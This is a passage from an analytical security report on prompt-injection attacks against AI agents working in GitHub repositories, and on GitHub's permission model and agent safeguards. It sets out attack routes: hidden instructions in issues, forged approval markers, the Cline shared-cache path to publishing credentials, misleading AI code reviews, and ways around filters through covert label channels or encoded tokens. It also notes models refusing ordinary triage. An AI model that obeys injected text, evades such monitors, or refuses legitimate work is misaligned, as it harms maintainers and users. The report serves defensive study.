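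The zeros came with refusals, as Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer to 22 of the 43 items and Claude Sonnet 5.5 returned none to 16. A refusal keeps the token safe but leaves the issue untriaged, so a stranger who can't steer an agent may still be able to stop it from handling an issue. Some refusals continued after the researchers removed the hidden text, which suggests that the visible text caused them.

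Each model was tested only once on each attack, with a generic prompt instead of the target's real one. No successes in 43 tries is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8%, using the same interval as for the GitInject tests. A live agent might also have been more or less vulnerable than the replay suggests, depending on its safeguards and on whether it continued beyond the first response. The 19% is therefore evidence that some of these attacks could work, but it is a poor estimate of how many did.

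### What the count leaves out

The rate of one in 3.3 million is a lower bound because the census counts only hidden text. It would have missed Invariant's demonstration against GitHub's MCP server, which used a visible issue, and Guan's attack on Anthropic's security reviewer, which used a pull request's title. The census also excludes attacks in code, commit messages and the configuration files that worked so well in GitInject, and it covers only public repositories.

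Coverage of comments and earlier months is thin. In August 2026, GH Archive held only about 2% as many issues as the crawl recorded, and it contains no pull request descriptions after early October 2025. The crawl is complete for new issues and pull requests, but it covers only four months and contains too few attacks to show a trend.

Some of the attackers may have been researchers. Six attacks sent data to services that security testers often use to prove that a command has run, and several targeted projects that pay for reports of flaws. The accounts that still existed had a median age of 2.8 years, so these mostly weren't throwaway accounts. Nakibly and Babo left out 11 declared, harmless security tests but kept any attempt that could have captured real secrets. That rule is sensible for measuring exposure, since the victim's agent would have leaked the secret whatever the attacker's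 motive, but it means the 43 can't be read as a count of criminals.

### Notes that anyone can forge

Two thirds of the findings are hidden markers that projects use to direct their own agents. In one project, an agent posts a hidden claim before working on an issue, waits eight seconds and rereads the thread, and the agent with the earliest claim gets the issue. The rate of such markers in new issues and pull requests grew fivefold between June and September 2026. Insiders and the projects' own bots wrote about 97% of the markers.

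The markers are plain text in public threads, so a stranger who can comment can type an identical one. Nakibly and Babo found 47 markers, in 10 projects, that record an approval, readiness to merge or a bypassed check. An agent that acts on such a marker without checking its author lets the stranger approve his own work. The researchers didn't inspect the projects' code for author checks, and they found no attack that copied a project's real marker. Whoever forged the triage note in the table invented its format.

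GitHub records who posted each comment, so the obvious fix is to check the marker's author, not its wording. Nakibly and Babo recommend this and advise projects to use authorship to decide which hidden text to remove. Removing all HTML comments stopped every attack in their replay, but it would also remove the projects' own markers.

But a trusted author can pass on a stranger's words. One attack took place in the repository of a small game bot for the chat service Discord. The bot turned its users' requests into GitHub issues, and the owner had a coding agent carry them out. One user requested a command that would also secretly award him a million points. GitHub could identify the account that filed the issue, but not the user who wrote the request. A triage bot can cause the same problem if it reads a stranger's issue and then posts a marker under its own trusted name. In Biba's terms,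 that marker is at level 0 regardless of its author field.

The researchers suggest that projects grant permission through a signal that only maintainers can set, such as a label. This works only if the triage bot can't set that label. In the replay, Luna applied the attacker's labels in four cases.

### An unauthorised release at Cline

Cline is the open-source coding agent that also appeared in the GitInject tests. On 17 February 2026 someone used a stolen publishing token to release an unauthorised version of its command-line tool on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Rizwan (2026) gives the company's account in *Post-mortem*.

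On 21 December 2025, Cline added a workflow that used Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action to triage new issues. Cline let any GitHub user trigger the workflow, which removed the author check that normally restricts the action to trusted people. It also gave the model a shell. A stranger could then write an issue that caused Claude to run commands on the machine handling the job.

The triage workflow could read the repository and write to issues, but it could not change code. However, it shared a cache of reusable files with the workflow that built Cline's nightly releases. An attacker who controlled the triage workflow could replace files in that cache. The release workflow would later load them and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing credentials.

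An administrator who checked the triage workflow's token would have found little to worry about, but the cache provided a way around the token's limits. In Miller's terms, the stranger had permission to open an issue but authority to publish software under Cline's name. Least privilege has to cover everything a job can influence, including files that a more powerful job will use later.

The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January. Cline didn't act until he published it on 9 February, and then removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes. While replacing its credentials, the company deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The page it checked showed no active tokens. Eight days later, someone used the exposed token.

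The unauthorised version was available for about eight hours. It contained the same program as the previous release, plus an instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source project. According to the security company StepSecurity, as quoted in Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*, people downloaded the unauthorised version roughly 4,000 times. Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. Cline found no other unauthorised release, no change to its source code and no theft of user data.

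Cline calls the addition benign, but a public vulnerability record, OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), classifies the package as malicious. Both are defensible. OpenClaw did no known harm to these users, but whoever held the token installed it on their computers without their consent and could have installed something much worse.

The post-mortem covers what an attacker could have done with the triage workflow, but not how the person who published the release got the token. Rizwan credits Khan with finding signs of compromise in the nightly workflows, which supports the suspected route without proving it. If the thief used that route, they must have steered the agent before Cline removed the workflow on 9 February. The incident is therefore strong evidence that an AI triage workflow exposed a project's publishing credentials, but weaker evidence that the thief used prompt injection to steal them.

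Cline has since removed its AI triage workflows and says that any future ones will be read-only and have no shell. Its release workflows no longer use the cache, and it no longer has a long-lived npm token. Rizwan compares giving a model a shell while it reads strangers' text to giving every GitHub user a shell, the same worst-case test that David C proposed. The census would probably not have counted an attack on this workflow, because Cline identified the injection point as the issue's title, which everyone can see.

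### Tokens stolen from the companies that held them

In April 2022 an intruder used OAuth tokens that GitHub had issued to Heroku, which hosts applications, and Travis CI, which builds and tests code, to download private repositories from dozens of organisations. No language model was involved. According to GitHub's *Security alert* (2022), the intruder listed the organisations that most users of the two applications belonged to, picked out interesting ones, and copied some of their private repositories.

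Heroku's *April 2022 Incident Review* traces its part of the theft to a token for a machine account, an account used by software rather than by a person. The token was in an archived private repository. Heroku believes the intruder reached that repository through another outside application, but couldn't confirm which one. The intruder used the machine account to get into a Heroku database on 7 April, downloaded customers' GitHub tokens, and began using them the next day.

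GitHub noticed the intrusion on 12 April, after the intruder had moved on to another system. The npm registry, which GitHub runs, used the affected applications, and its private repositories contained a key to its storage on Amazon's cloud. GitHub detected the intruder when that key was used. GitHub's *npm security update* (2022) lists the losses, which included names, email addresses and password hashes for about 100,000 users from a 2015 archive, as well as private packages belonging to two organisations. The company found no sign that the intruder had altered a published package.

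The case casts doubt on whether a service can rely on its own judgement of applications. GitHub itself used the Heroku and Travis CI applications, and for several days its systems accepted valid tokens from a thief. GitHub revoked the tokens tied to its own and npm's use of the applications on the evening it discovered the theft, and asked Heroku and Travis CI to revoke the rest.

The 2025 theft from Drift involved an AI product, but again no known prompt injection. Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites and connect to other systems, such as Salesforce, where they keep customer records. Drift's owner, Salesloft, hired the security firm Mandiant, which found that intruders had been in Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June, according to ITPro's *Salesloft Drift hackers had access to company GitHub account for months*. The intruders then entered Drift's environment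 on Amazon's cloud and took the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' systems. In September, The Hacker News (2025) reported that nobody yet knew how the intruders had entered the GitHub account.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that from about 8 to 18 August the intruders exported large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce accounts and searched it for passwords and cloud keys. They also used Drift's tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The theft did not result from a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, though only 22 had confirmed an impact by early September.

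Drift's customers also depended on Salesloft to tell them what had happened. In an alert on 20 August, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not mention that anyone had stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Google issued a public warning six days later.

The table compares what the intruder had to break into in each case.

| Case | What the intruder had to breach | What the stolen credentials opened | Known harm |
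| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cline, 2026 | No account or server, if the suspected route is right, because any GitHub user could open an issue | Publishing on npm | One unauthorised release, available for about eight hours |
| Heroku, 2022 | A machine account, then a database of customers' tokens | Customers' GitHub repositories | Copies of private code, and further theft from npm |
| Drift, 2025 | Salesloft's GitHub account, then Drift's cloud environment | Customers' Salesforce records and some email | Data theft from numerous companies |

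Breaching Heroku or Drift gave the intruder the tokens of many customers at once, while the flaw in Cline's workflow exposed one project. This helps to explain why the older kind of theft has done more harm. A service that set its priorities by past damage would start with the tokens that vendors store, whether or not their products contain a language model. The Cline route matters because an attacker could begin without a stolen password or a flaw in a vendor's server, though getting from the issue to the publishing token still took skill.

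### How much comfort is there in a low rate?

The census is reassuring for most projects. It found one attack with hidden text per 3.3 million items, so a project that receives 5,000 issues, pull requests and comments a year would expect one about every 660 years. Four of the five models in the replay resisted everything, and the Cline release did little damage. One could reasonably argue from these figures that the ordinary trust GitHub gives to applications is enough.

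But the average includes a vast number of repositories where no agent reads anything, and attackers don't choose targets at random. The four recorded attacks on Gemini CLI were in issues numbered from 21,573 to 28,901. GitHub numbers issues and pull requests in one sequence, so there were four attacks in roughly 7,300 items, or about one in 1,800. Counting from the first attack to the last exaggerates the rate, but even if the true rate were ten times lower, it would be more than 100 times the census average.

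The evidence that a successful injection attack on a repository would do severe harm is incomplete, and rests mostly on what attackers could have done with the access. The Heroku and Drift thefts show that stolen tokens can do severe damage, but prompt injection played no known part in either. The Cline incident suggests that a repository agent can expose equally valuable credentials, but the person who used them chose a mild payload.

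A rate of zero would not have justified ordinary trust either. Attackers used valid tokens stolen from Heroku and Drift, and the services that accepted them had no flaw to repair. Even if prompt injection attempts stopped, GitHub would still have to plan for the theft of tokens from well-regarded applications. The low rate is evidence only against treating applications with language models much more strictly than others.

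The owner of a small project with a label bot can reasonably decide that the risk is too low to worry about. GitHub has less reason to do so, because it offers the same kinds of token to that project and to Gemini CLI. Anyone can copy the attacks already online. If one of them starts working against a widely used triage agent, the rate measured in 2026 will be a poor guide to the rate the following week.

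## How narrowly repository access can be limited

A token with narrow permissions limits the damage from an attack, regardless of how often attacks occur or how badly the model resists them. Least privilege is therefore the obvious first defence against an application the service can't rely on. How much danger it removes depends on how closely GitHub's permissions fit the job, and on how much harm an attacker can do with only the permissions the job needs.

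### A reviewer that reads and comments

The smallest useful job for an AI reviewer is to read one pull request and post a comment on it. The table gives the narrowest permission for each part of that job, according to the March 2026 version of GitHub's API reference, which includes *REST API endpoints for pull request reviews*.

| What the reviewer has to do | Narrowest permission | What else that permission allows |
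| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the pull request's description and changed files | "Pull requests" read, or none if the repository is public | Reading every other pull request in the repository, with its comments and reviews |
| Read the surrounding code, if the review needs it | "Contents" read, or none if the repository is public | Copying the rest of the repository's code |
| Post a comment in the discussion | "Issues" write or "Pull requests" write | With "Issues" write, commenting on any issue or pull request, pinning comments and managing issues |
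| Attach comments to particular lines | "Pull requests" write | Approving or rejecting any pull request, editing its title and description, closing it, or pointing it at another branch |

Any of these permissions also gives the app read access to the repository's metadata, and the app's developer can't turn that access off. An older edition of GitHub's documentation says that this metadata reveals no sensitive private information.

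The access listed in every row covers the whole repository, although the job concerns one pull request. A vendor can request a token limited to a single repository, but GitHub doesn't offer one limited to a single pull request. An instruction hidden in one pull request could therefore make the reviewer comment on another.

In the third row, the vendor can choose between "Issues" write and "Pull requests" write. GitHub treats every pull request as a kind of issue, so an app with "Issues" write can comment on pull requests, but it can't submit an approving review, which requires "Pull requests" write. However, its comments appear in the general discussion instead of beside the lines they concern, and it can interfere with the project's issues. For an app that only gives advice, preventing approvals seems worth these drawbacks, unless the project's issues start automated jobs.

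A new GitHub App has no permissions, and GitHub's responses identify the permission each request requires, so the developer can add only what the app needs. If the developer later asks for more, whoever installed the app can decline, and the installation continues with its old permissions.

### Permissions that bundle several actions

Commenting on a line and approving a pull request use the same permission and the same kind of request, in which the application sets one field to COMMENT, REQUEST_CHANGES or APPROVE. A careful developer hard-codes COMMENT so that an injected instruction cannot turn the review into an approval, as it could if the model filled in the field.

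GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* says that where a repository requires reviews, only approvals from people with write or admin permission count towards a merge. A team should test whether its AI reviewer's approval counts before relying on that rule.

GitHub requires "Contents" write permission to merge a pull request, and the same permission lets an application push its own code. A bot that should only merge what people have approved can therefore also change the code, unless a branch rule stops it. In *PAT tokens unable to add to merge a PR*, mhemmings describes a fine-grained token that could approve pull requests but couldn't set one to merge automatically until it had "Contents" write, which seemed excessive. A reply suggests that the software was calling the wrong part of the API, so a bug may partly explain the problem.

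Vendors complain about the bundles too. Aviator's *MergeQueue GitHub app permissions* says that GitHub lets the company request only "fairly broad groups of permissions". To read a repository's branch protection rules, Aviator's merging tool has to request a permission that also covers repository settings, teams and collaborators. Aviator promises to use only the part it needs. In Miller's terms, that promise is about behaviour, and it doesn't protect people who install the tool if someone steals Aviator's key.

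GitHub could divide the bundles further, as it already has for apps that create repositories, which can request "Repository creation" instead of the much broader "Administration". A permission that allowed comments but not approvals would similarly suit the AI reviewer. Each division makes the list longer for installers, though, and finer permissions don't help an installer who stops reading it. Comments and approvals still seem worth separating, because so many AI reviewers need to comment but not approve.

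### Public text and public output

A token limited to one repository doesn't stop the reviewer from reading other public repositories. Anyone can list the changed files of a public pull request without a token, and an app that acts for a user can read public resources without being granted permission. This exposes no secrets, but even a reviewer that never receives outside contributions can read an injected instruction in another project's code. Changing the token can't prevent this, so the vendor has to restrict the model's tools or the machine's network access.

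Read access has the opposite problem, because it can turn into disclosure. Whether it does depends on who sees the reviewer's output:

- If the token covers one public repository, the code it can read is already public.
- If it covers one private repository, the comments go to people who can read that repository anyway.
- If it covers both, the reviewer can copy private code into a public comment.

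GitLost needed the third arrangement, which GitHub's permissions don't rule out. A user with 48 private repositories and 2 public ones who gives a token access to all 50 creates 48 × 2 = 96 routes from a private repository to a public one. Using a separate token for each repository closes all 96, as long as the application also starts work on each repository with an empty context. If a vendor keeps one memory for all of a customer's repositories, private text could still move between them, and GitHub wouldn't see it. An application with access to the open web could also send private code out without posting anything on GitHub.

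### How much access goes unused

The best-known measurement of excess access in workflows is old. *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) found, as cited by Parkinson and colleagues, that 99.8% of 447,000 workflows had more privileges than they needed.

A share as high as 99.8% reflects GitHub's default more than it reflects 447,000 separate decisions. At the time, a workflow that didn't specify permissions usually got a token with write access. GitHub has since made read-only the default for new organisations and new personal repositories, while existing ones kept their settings. More maintainers now set their workflows' permissions explicitly than in 2022. The figure is therefore a poor estimate for today, but it shows how strongly a default can determine access across a platform.

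The old settings still exist, as do the flaws that make them dangerous. GitHub (2023) published advice on tightening workflow permissions after researchers from Purdue and North Carolina State University found many workflows open to command injection, in which a stranger's text becomes part of a command that the job runs. This flaw can occur without a language model, and a read-only token limits it in the same way.

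Newer counts depend heavily on the scanner used. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) compares security scanners on 596 workflows and finds that they interpret the same weaknesses differently, so they report very different numbers. Two surveys may disagree about how many workflows have excess permissions simply because they used different scanners.

No published study appears to measure the access given to LLM applications that teams install on GitHub. Anyone can count the workflow files in public repositories, but mostly only GitHub and the vendor can see which repositories an installation covers and which permissions it uses. Single cases, such as CodeRabbit's write access to code, suggest that some vendors ask for more access than reviewing requires, but they don't show how common this is. GitHub could work that out from its own records. Installers would learn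 more from a report of the permissions an app hasn't used for three months than from the list they see today.

Parkinson and colleagues collect some evidence from other sources. In one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, identities used only 1% of their permissions. Another vendor reports that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been reasonable, but relying on such prompts as a safeguard requires some evidence that users rejected the right 7%. In a test with 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary over 30% of the time.

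### Making access expensive to hold

A token with fixed permissions suits a reviewer that does one job. For a coding assistant whose tasks change, Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, in which an agent borrows access and pays for it by the minute. The agent starts with a small baseline of access. Within limits the owner sets, it can request more from an issuer, the trusted component that hands out credentials. It sees the price of each option before choosing and can return access early to save money.

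The payment comes from a budget that refills over time. The cost per minute is

ρ = s × Σ (h × w),

where the sum runs over everything the agent has borrowed. The weight w measures the power of each item. In the proposal's example it is 1 for reading and 3 for writing, and changing a repository's settings would be 9. The factor h starts at 1 and rises with each recent request, which makes a burst of requests expensive.

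The factor s follows Meta's Rule of Two. It multiplies the basic price according to how many of three dangerous properties a session has: untrusted input, sensitive data, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. The factor is 1.5 for one property and 3 for two. The issuer refuses any access that would give a session all three. As with Biba's low-water mark, a session keeps these properties after the agent has returned the access.

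In the worked example, a user maintains two public repositories and has 48 private ones. By default, the agent reads public issues, so every session begins with untrusted input. When asked to repair a failing build, it can borrow read access to the code for 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Read and write access together would use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. The agent reads for six minutes to find the fault, then adds write access for another six. Both together now use 14 units a minute because the second request raised the rate slightly. The agent then returns both, having used 9 + 84 = 93 units. Borrowing both for 20 minutes from the start would have used 240 units and given an attacker more than three times as long to use the write access.

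Later, the agent receives an injected instruction to collect private code and publish it. It borrows read access to one private repository a minute, and by the eighth it is using 49.3 units of its budget a minute. It has too little left for a ninth, so the issuer asks the owner, who sees a single request that grows to 22 private repositories during a task that was meant to summarize issues. Ten minutes later the budget runs out and the agent loses access to all eight. The agent tries twice to open a public pull request, the second time after losing that access. The issuer refuses both times because the session has already handled private data.

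The refusals prevented the leak in this example. The budget gave much weaker protection because it only limited how long the agent could read private code. With the example's full budget of 600 units and a refill of 5 a minute, the guaranteed limit for one hour is 600 + 5 × 60 = 900 units, or up to 900 minutes of read access across all repositories. Repeated requests and access that uses more than one unit a minute would lower the real total, but copying a repository can take seconds. Parkinson and colleagues accept that their limit bounds exposure and not harm. They advise forbidding any access whose misuse would be irreversible, or requiring approval each time.

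The numbers are illustrative and the example comes from a short simulation, so it isn't evidence of how real agents would behave. A model might ignore the prices, or save so much of its budget that it fails at its task. An attacker could also drain the budget to stop legitimate work. Because of the refusals, an agent that has read strangers' issues and private code couldn't publish that code without a special exception, even when the code's owner wanted it to.

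The guarantees also assume that the issuer knows every way the agent can act, and that the agent's caches disappear when the session ends. Cline's shared cache would have broken the second assumption, and a budget for the triage token wouldn't have covered the publishing credentials.

GitHub could adopt the refusals without the prices. The refusals resemble the ban on public comments, a rule that would have stopped GitLost, but GitHub would need a way to tell when an application had discarded its context.

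### Testing whether a permission is needed

*Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether permissions are necessary, which prices cannot show. For configuration files such as AGENTS.md, it removes permissions one at a time and checks whether the agent can still do its work.

In one example, a developer asks an agent to rename a function, but the repository's configuration file contains an instruction to upload an archive to an outside server first. A language model translates that instruction into three permissions: to read the archive, run the transfer program and connect to the server. Aletheia runs the agent once with all three permissions and then once without each, restoring the project before every run. The instruction stays in the file throughout, so only the agent's access changes. If the renamed function passes its tests both with and without a permission, the task didn't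 need that permission, and Aletheia flags the file. Testing n permissions takes n + 1 runs, so this example takes four.

Removing a permission doesn't always reduce an agent's access. For example, an agent that may read a whole folder can still read a file inside it after losing separate permission for that file. Aletheia therefore draws a conclusion only if the restricted run actually allowed less access. It also treats each permission separately, so it can't find the smallest sufficient set. An agent with two editing tools, for instance, may be able to lose either one, but not both.

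| Files tested | Number | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With an injected attack | 314 | 314 |
| Harmless | 85 | 3 |

The attacks came from AIShellJack, and most of the harmless files came from real repositories. Testing a harmless file took 44 seconds on average and cost about $0.22, so the test is cheap enough to repeat whenever someone changes the file.

These results are good but narrow. Shi and colleagues used one model and one task, and renaming a function needs so little access that almost any request for more looks unnecessary, whether it comes from an attacker or from a maintainer who wants the agent to run a deployment script. The 3.5% false alarm rate is also a bigger problem in practice than it looks, because attacks are rare. If one file in a thousand were malicious, Aletheia would raise about 35 false alarms for each attack it caught. The attacks also came from a fixed collection,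 and nobody wrote them to evade this test.

Aletheia restricts files, programs and network connections on the agent's machine. It doesn't test GitHub's permissions, but its method should work for them too. A vendor could run its reviewer on sample pull requests, with a different permission removed from its token each time. If the reviews were just as good without write access to "Contents", the vendor would have a reason to stop asking for it. GitHub could require such a test before listing an app on its marketplace, although the vendor would choose which version GitHub tested.

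### Harm inside the permitted task

Suppose a language-model reviewer has a token that only lets it read and comment on pull requests in one public repository, and it has no access to secrets. A stranger opens a pull request that weakens the login code and causes the reviewer to report that the change looks safe. A maintainer trusts the report and merges the change. The reviewer has helped put a back door into the project, even though it used only the permissions its job requires.

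Neither proposal would catch this. Elastic least privilege would treat the misleading comment the same as an honest one. Aletheia's method wouldn't flag the permission to comment, because the reviewer needs it to do its job. A narrower token can prevent the reviewer from approving anything, but no token can allow only correct reviews.

The GitInject tests didn't measure how often a maintainer would merge a flaw after a misleading review, and nobody seems to have tested that since. Few people appear to be using hidden text to mislead review agents. Of the 43 attacks that Nakibly and Babo found, 2 addressed a code review agent, 17 addressed triage agents and 5 addressed agents in automated jobs. This is only weakly reassuring, because an attacker doesn't need hidden text to mislead a reviewer. A plausible explanation in the visible description or a reassuring comment in the code might be enough.

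Coding agents have the same problem. The Discord user who wanted a million points also asked the agent to keep the award secret during review and to disguise it with an encoding. The agent needed write access to build any feature that users requested, and this one required nothing more. The user named no credential or forbidden tool, so a permission check would not have blocked the request.

Least privilege removes much of the danger of theft and direct changes to the code, provided that vendors request few permissions and GitHub's permission bundles are narrow enough to allow this. A team has to guard against an AI reviewer's bad judgement by giving its opinion less weight. The reviewer's approval shouldn't count towards the number a merge requires, and the person who merges should read the code as if no review existed. The team then gives up much of the time it hoped to save by installing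 the reviewer.

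## How GitHub confines its own AI agents

When a vendor runs an application on its own servers, GitHub can do little more than limit the token and enforce the repository's rules. For the AI agents it builds itself, GitHub also controls the machine, the network connection, the tools and what happens to the model's output. Its design documents for these agents show what a repository service does when it has that control and assumes that an agent will be compromised.

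The most detailed documents cover GitHub Agentic Workflows, the product that Levi attacked in GitLost. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, reports that the product left preview on 28 October 2026 and now works in every repository on github.com.

GitHub's *Under the hood*, an architecture post from March 2026, gives two reasons for a new design. Agents reason about what they read and act on their own, so they "cannot be trusted by default", especially when they read untrusted text. Everything in an ordinary GitHub Actions job also shares one trust domain, so a rogue agent can reach credentials meant for other parts of the job. GitHub assumes that the agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, communicate through unintended channels, and abuse permitted ones.

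GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the product's design document, assumes that an attacker can run any code inside the agent's container. It excludes attacks on hardware and cryptography, as well as covert channels, which carry information by means not intended for communication. If an attacker steers a triage bot into spelling out a key through its choice of labels, the bot is arguably using a covert channel.

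Both documents are GitHub's descriptions of its own product, so they show what GitHub decided to distrust but can't establish how well the design resists an attack.

### One issue on its way through a triage workflow

Suppose a public project uses an agentic workflow to label new issues and post a short reply. A stranger opens an issue that contains instructions to publish the job's credentials and push a change to the main branch. The team has let the agent read strangers' issues, and the model follows the instructions.

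One safeguard runs before the issue exists. A maintainer writes the workflow in a Markdown file, and a compiler turns it into an ordinary GitHub Actions file. The compiler rejects invalid settings and pins each outside component to an exact version, so that someone who takes over a component can't slip new code into the workflow. In strict mode, which is the default, it also blocks write permissions for the agent. If the compiler is correct, these checks catch a maintainer's mistakes, but they don't catch settings that are valid but unwise, such as one that lets the agent read every repository, public and private.

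When the issue arrives, one job checks the role of whoever triggered the workflow, and another cleans the text. The cleaning cuts off very long text, replaces links to unlisted sites with "(redacted)" and disarms mentions that would notify other users. It also changes angle brackets to round ones, so an HTML comment stops being markup but its words stay in the text. Nakibly and Babo stopped every attack in their replay by deleting such comments. GitHub's cleaning prevents some side effects, but the model still receives the instruction and can be steered by it. The role check helps only if the person who triggered the run also wrote the text, but an automated rule can assign a stranger's issue, as it did in GitLost.

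The agent then runs in a container, an isolated environment on the runner, with a restricted view of the machine's files. If the stranger takes control of everything inside the container, he can't reach the memory of the other components unless he can exploit a flaw in the container software, the operating system or the virtual machine underneath. GitHub acknowledges that if this layer fails, the protections above it may fail too. According to Rojas, teams can now run the agent in a small virtual machine, which is usually a stronger barrier than a container.

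A firewall sends the agent's web traffic through a proxy that allows only listed domains, so the model can't send what it has read to the stranger's server. This protects the data only if the stranger can't collect it through a listed site, so a team that adds a public file-sharing site gives up much of the protection.

The agent also has to call its model provider, which requires an API key. The Comment and Control attacks worked because the agent could access such credentials. In this design, a separate container holds the key and forwards the agent's requests, so the model has no key to publish. GitHub warns that this proxy doesn't authenticate the code that calls it. Code that the stranger runs in the agent's container could therefore still use the model at the owner's expense.

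A spending cap limits that expense. Rojas gives the default as 1,000 AI credits, or $10, per run. GitInject's successful attack on the owner's bill would have stayed well below this cap. The cap also applies to each run separately, so fifty hostile issues could cost as much as $500.

The agent gets its tools through a gateway, which runs each MCP server in its own container, holds the servers' credentials and offers only the tools on a list. If the list contains only tools for reading, an agent told to push code has no tool for doing so. The protection also depends on the gateway's token, because a broad token lets the same tools read more repositories. The job's own permissions are read-only too, so controlling the agent isn't enough to let a stranger change the repository.

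### Staged writes

To label an issue, an agent with read-only access calls a tool that saves the request in a file. Nothing changes in the repository until the agent has finished. GitHub calls these saved requests safe outputs.

Ordinary code then checks the file. It drops any type of action the workflow's author didn't allow, enforces limits such as three pull requests per run, and removes secrets and unwanted links. The project in this example allows only labels and one comment, so the push fails. The label bot's list of five labels also limits what the model can do, but the vendor's code enforces that list and GitHub can't see it. With safe outputs, GitHub supplies the code that enforces the limit and runs it where the model can't access it.

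These checks catch a harmful action only if it looks different from a permitted one, so a misleading reply with no links or secrets passes. A further step removes credentials from the job's files before storing the files, but it matches only exact values and would miss an encoded copy. At least one attacker in the census asked for a disguised copy of a token, which is a good reason to keep the token away from the agent.

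A second AI agent then reads the proposed actions, any code changes and the original prompt, and classifies the output as safe or unsafe. If it finds a threat, the workflow stops and writes nothing. This agent has no write permissions and can't see the first agent's running state, but by default it uses the same AI engine. It also reads material that the stranger may have influenced, so he can try to steer both agents. Adaptive attackers usually beat the detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested, and GitLost got past GitHub's guardrails. This check is a useful extra filter, but a team shouldn't rely on it.

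After a safe verdict, separate jobs make the changes, each with the permissions for its task. The job that posts a comment can write to issues, and the job that opens a pull request can write to code and pull requests. The model runs in neither job. Authors can also require a person's approval before any of these jobs starts.

GitHub keeps logs at each boundary. The firewall records destinations, the proxy records model requests and the gateway records tool calls. The workflow also stores its prompts and outputs. The logs don't prevent anything, and they help only if someone reads them, but they give GitHub information it lacks about outside vendors' agents. GitHub can keep the stranger's text, the model's tool calls and the resulting comment in one place, which makes it much easier to find out why an agent acted.

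The agent's job loads a cache of reusable files when it starts and saves one when it ends, before the second agent gives its verdict. A team that shares this cache with its release workflow, as Cline did, could create a way around the staged writes.

If all the safeguards work, a stranger who completely controls the model in this run can still have a wrong label applied, post a reply in the project's name and use up to $10 worth of model time. If the agent can also read private repositories, the reply may contain private text.

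### Whose text the agent may read

In a public repository, the agent doesn't read strangers' issues by default, although the example assumed that it does. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, a post by GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, describes a filter that withholds items below a chosen level of trust. An item's level depends on its author's relationship to the repository and on whether a maintainer has endorsed it.

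| Level | What belongs to it | Workflows for which GitHub Next suggests it as the minimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merged | Merged pull requests and commits on the default branch | Code review and refactoring |
| Approved | Text by owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories | Documentation |
| Unapproved | Text by contributors, including first-time contributors | Triage and labelling |
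| None | Text by anonymous users and first-time users with no history | |

Each minimum admits its own level and those above it in the table. The default for public repositories is "approved". Named users can also be blocked, in which case the agent never receives their text. The filter closely resembles Biba's strict integrity policy.

Suggesting this setting for code review is odd, because a reviewer that sees only merged work can't use its filtered tools to read an unmerged pull request. The setting is better suited to an agent that looks for problems in existing code than to one that examines newcomers' contributions.

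Maintainers can change the level of a single item. Suppose a new user's crash report starts at "none". When a maintainer adds a label that the workflow recognises as approval, the report rises to "approved". If the workflow also counts a thumbs-down as disapproval and another maintainer gives one, the report falls back to "none", because disapproval overrides approval. A block on the author overrides both. The team has to keep the approval label off the list of labels that its triage agent can apply, because a manipulated agent might otherwise be able to approve a stranger's text.

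The filter screens text by its author, so it misses a stranger's words that a trusted author passes on. It treats everything in a private repository as approved, whoever first wrote it. GitHub Next points out that an intruder who takes over a maintainer's account also gets that maintainer's level of trust. The filter covers what the agent fetches through the GitHub MCP server and GitHub's command-line tool, but the text of the issue that started the run can enter the prompt separately, through the cleaning step.

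Underneath the levels is a method called decentralised information flow control. It gives the agent and every item two sets of tags: integrity tags for how trustworthy something is, and secrecy tags for the private sources it came from. If S is the set of secrecy tags and I is the set of integrity tags, the rules are:

- The agent may read an item if S(item) ⊆ S(agent) and I(item) ⊇ I(agent).
- The agent may write to a place if S(agent) ⊆ S(place) and I(place) ⊆ I(agent).

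An agent that may read the private repository `web-app` carries that repository's secrecy tag. Under the rule, an agent can write only where the destination has all of the agent's secrecy tags. A public issue has none, so this agent wouldn't be allowed to comment on it, whatever the comment contains. This rule would have blocked the leak in GitLost. But GitHub Next says that the product only tracks secrecy and doesn't yet enforce it, so the filter can't prevent leaks between repositories. Rojas reports that the October release added enclaves meant to prevent such leaks, which may close some of the gap.

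A triage agent saves maintainers the most time on reports by people they don't know, but the filter hides those reports from it by default. The minimum that GitHub Next suggests for triage lets through reports by regular contributors but still hides a first report by someone with no history. Lowering the minimum to "none" makes the agent fully useful again, and the project then depends on the container, the firewall and the staged writes for protection. A maintainer can instead approve each newcomer's report by hand, but has to read it first, which is part of the work the agent was supposed to save.

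### The limits on Copilot

When a developer assigns an issue to Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, it writes code and opens a pull request. *How GitHub's agentic security principles make our AI agents as secure as possible* (Zhade, November 2025) lists three risks for such agents: leaked data, confusion over who is responsible for an action, and prompt injection. Zhade asks who gave the order if one person writes an issue and another assigns it to Copilot, a question that a token can't settle.

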